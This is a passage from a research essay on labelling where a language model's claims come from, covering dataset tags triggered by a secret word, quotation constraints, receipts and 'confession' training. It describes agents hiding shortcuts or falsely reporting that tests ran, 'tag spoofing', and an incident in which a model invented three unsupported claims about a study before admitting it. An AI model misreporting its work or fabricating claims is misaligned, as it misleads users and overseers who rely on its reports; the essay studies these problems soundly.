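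*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five training datasets its own tag, instead of tagging individual documents. Each example appeared twice in training, once as normal and once with a secret trigger word at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. Developers can later put the trigger before a question to get an answer with a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

Two models with 8 billion parameters gave the right tag about 96% of the time on held-out questions from the five datasets. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters was right about 98% of the time. Since an outside program can choose the tag as well as the models can, their high score doesn't show that they have special access to the origin of their answers.

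The results on one of the datasets, WMDP, give a stronger reason for doubt. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Qwen-3-8B answered 77% of its test questions correctly before any of this training and 78% afterwards. Yet the trained model attributed every WMDP answer to WMDP. It had probably learned most of those answers in its earlier training, for which no tag existed. The tag reliably identifies the kind of question but may often be wrong about where the model learned the answer.

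DebugLM could still help a developer find which dataset made a model write insecure code. It doesn't help a reader decide which sentence in an answer to check, because a tag covers the whole answer and a dataset may contain thousands of examples. Mo and colleagues also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone deliberately trains a model to emit false tags.

Developers can also trace an answer to its source without asking the model. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, then used a separate program to rank the articles by how likely each was to be the source of a given answer. The right article appeared in the top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. This may be useful to an auditor who can read ten articles, but it isn't accurate enough for printing a source beside each sentence.

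### Quotations and records that software supplies

Software can prevent a model from misquoting by controlling which words it may write. After its first round of training, GopherCite's underlying model quoted word for word about 75% of the time. To remove the remaining errors, Menick and colleagues gave quotations a special format. Once the model opens a quotation, the software assigns zero probability to any word that would not continue an exact passage from the document. If the model has copied "Visits fell from 47,000 in" from the library's report, and those words occur only once, the next word must be "2024".

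This guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the claim, are a fair selection or are true. Suppose the council's minutes contain the sentence "The reading room will close on Saturdays unless the county renews its grant". The software would allow the model to quote only "The reading room will close on Saturdays". GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence from authoritative sources when Menick and colleagues gave it questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

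Restricting citations to real titles has similar limits. Cite Pretrain's software prevented the model from inventing references, but most of the references were still wrong.

When an agent uses a tool, the software can attach the record of the call instead of letting the model describe it. An agent's report on a program might contain a box, filled in by the software, that reads "Test run at 14:02: 41 passed, 2 failed". The agent can't create the box without running the tests, and it can't change the numbers. But a test with a mock client could still pass while the real plugin hangs, and a search tool could print a misleading message. The sentence beside the box also needs checking, since the agent might write that the two failures don't matter.

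Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, uses *receipt* for a pointer that a third party can check against an unchanged file. A citation, by contrast, is only a pointer that the model asserts. Sánchez adds that readers must be able to open the file, which rules out pointers to a private archive.

The audit itself shows that receipts can prove scores were copied accurately even when some of those scores are wrong. Sánchez tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents and linked every measured result to a stored file. A program confirmed that all 420 entries matched. But a review of the scoring found two defective questions and a third whose expected answer included something the question hadn't asked for. On that third question, only 12 of 36 answers were marked correct, all from three models that happened to include the extra detail.

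### Rewarding a separate honest report

When one score covers both doing a task and reporting on it, a model can score higher by hiding a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that scores the two separately. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, a *confession*, reporting whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

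The confession earns a reward only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main task. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from misbehaving.

Suppose an agent earns T points for a report that falsely claims the tests ran, and can earn h more for an honest confession. The agent keeps the T points if it confesses, so any positive h makes honesty the higher-scoring choice, provided that the judge can tell an honest confession from a dishonest one. If the agent lost the T points by confessing, honesty would raise its score only if h were greater than T.

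That condition is easy to meet for test runs, because the judge can read the transcript. It is much harder for the figure of 41,000 when the report is in the context and the model also knows the figure from training. The judge would need an experiment to tell which source the model used, and a judge that guesses would reward confessions that sound honest. Confessions are therefore more promising for agents' actions than for the sources of individual claims.

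Confessions also leave the original answer unchanged. A user who reads only the main report will still believe that the tests ran, and the training continues to reward that report. A company could show users the confession or use it to block the answer. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept, and its researchers hypothesize that it will produce fully honest confessions.

### Labelling context and memory directly

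The most direct approach would be to train a model to write "from the report" or "from memory" beside each claim and reward it for being right. There seems to be very little published work of this kind, and the tests of the methods above measure other things:

| Method | What the mark names | What the test checked |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | A quotation | Whether raters found the answer plausible and supported |
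| SelfCite | Sentences in the context | Whether GPT-4o found the statement supported |
| Cite Pretrain | A training document | Whether the document supports the claim or is the expected one |
| DebugLM | A training dataset | Whether the question came from that dataset |

One variant of Cite Pretrain comes fairly close to marking what is grounded and what is inferred. Huang and colleagues trained it to read retrieved passages and to cite both those passages (external citations) and documents from its training (internal citations). A reader could treat an internal citation as a mark that the claim came from memory. But the researchers compared the variant with others as search quality varied, which doesn't test whether a claim with an internal citation came from memory.

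Researchers can already produce the labels that such training would need. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a model answers questions about capital cities while its prompt favours a wrong answer. If the model prefers the true capital, the researchers label the answer "memorized", and if it prefers the wrong one, they label it "in-context". They assign these labels without the model reporting its own source.

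A developer could also use the substitution test to create training data. The model would answer from a document and mark the source of each figure. The test would determine the correct marks, and training would reward the model for matching them. The developer would then evaluate the model on documents and kinds of change that were not used in training.

Simple accuracy would be a poor score for this test. In the substitution experiments, about 8% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory, so a model that marked everything "from the document" would be right about 92% of the time. Evaluators would have to report accuracy separately for remembered claims and for claims from the document.

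A model might still learn to write "from memory" beside famous facts, which it is more likely to know already, without detecting where it got them in a particular answer. The final test should therefore include famous facts that the model did take from the document. Claims that depend on both memory and the document would need their own label, and the method does not cover paraphrased opinions that contain no figure to change.

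Models trained with blank and mismatched images learned to decline questions about pictures they didn't have, which gives some reason for optimism that models can also learn to mark what they infer. But a blank image is visible in the model's context, whereas the use of a remembered fact may be much harder for the model to detect.

### When the mark itself is false

A mark such as "from the report, page 2" is itself a claim about evidence, so it can be false. Adding "I checked this mark" would not solve the problem, because that claim could also be false.

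This objection is right about marks that a model writes without any outside control, but other marks can still be useful. Drivers rely on petrol gauges, which can also be wrong, because somebody tested that type of gauge against known amounts of petrol. Developers can likewise test marks against experiments that establish where the claims came from. When software fills in the mark from a record, the mark doesn't depend on the model's wording.

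The test has to resemble real use. A model might mark its sources carefully in short answers about dates but not in a long report. Anthropic's tests of short code summaries similarly did poorly at predicting how its models would report on hundreds of files. Developers would also have to repeat the test after further training, which can change how the model uses the marks.

Asking a model about its earlier claims is a weaker check, as an incident in Sánchez's audit illustrates. On 3 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was helping Sánchez prepare the paper. It presented accurate tables from the result files but made three unsupported claims about the study. It misdescribed the purpose of a program, said the paper didn't test questions needing many linked steps, and analyzed likely criticisms based on a study design it hadn't verified. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked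 the documents. The model wrote "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine" less than an hour after its first false claim.

The admission is good evidence that this model can produce an accurate correction when someone challenges it. It adds little evidence that the three claims were false, because the documents had already shown that. It also does not show that the tables were real, which Sánchez could confirm only from the result files.

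The model's apology is poor evidence of why the false claims occurred. The model also wrote that they weren't errors of memory but "statements I invented to sound complete". That explanation is plausible and fits what is known about how training can reward text that seems complete. But the model wrote it after the challenge, with the accusation in its context, and may have produced a suitable apology without any access to the cause. That would be another case of post-rationalisation, this time about the model's own conduct.

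A fair test would also challenge true statements, such as the accurate tables, just as it would with agents asked whether they have finished. Sánchez didn't run such a test and presents the incident as a single observation. Sánchez left the transcript out of the public files and offers it to reviewers on request, so for most readers the incident doesn't meet the paper's own standard for a receipt.

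### What marks cost readers

Even accurate marks take up space and attention. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of PaperTrail, the interface that showed researchers which of a model's claims were supported by scientific papers, gives an idea of how much. NASA staff edited a model's comparison of four papers on exploring Mars and its defence of one of those papers against critics, with about twenty minutes for each task. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary source citations for the other.

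| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the model's text (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the difference in reliance was not. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, trust and the amount of text kept were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

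It would be easy to conclude that readers ignore marks, but the measure of reliance is a crude one. It is

1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer version),

after software removes common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 remaining words and a researcher corrects the one false figure in it, reliance falls only from 1 to 0.993. A researcher who used the marks perfectly could therefore look almost the same as one who ignored them. A better study would plant errors in the text and count how many people fixed.

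The participants' comments suggest that many had no time to act on their doubts. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one reported relying on the AI more because of it. Others complained about slow responses. PaperTrail marked whether papers supported a claim, not whether the model had taken the claim from them, so readers might respond differently to a plain "from memory" label.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple marks by default and more detail on request or for harder questions. Another way to reduce clutter would be to mark only the exceptions, such as two claims in a 25-claim summary that came from memory. But the absence of a mark would then imply that a claim came from the document, and if the model failed to mark one of those two, the reader would see no warning.

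Too much caution has a cost as well. Suppose that training deducts k points when a model wrongly marks a claim "from the report" and 1 point when it wrongly marks a claim "from memory". If the model's estimate of the chance that the claim came from the report is p, it loses fewer points on average by writing "from the report" only when (1 − p) × k is less than p, or

p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 9, the model should write "from memory" unless it is more than 90% sure of the report. A developer worried about false claims of reading might choose this penalty, but the model could then attach a warning to half the accurate paraphrases in a summary. Readers would soon learn to skip the warnings, including those beside claims that did come from memory.
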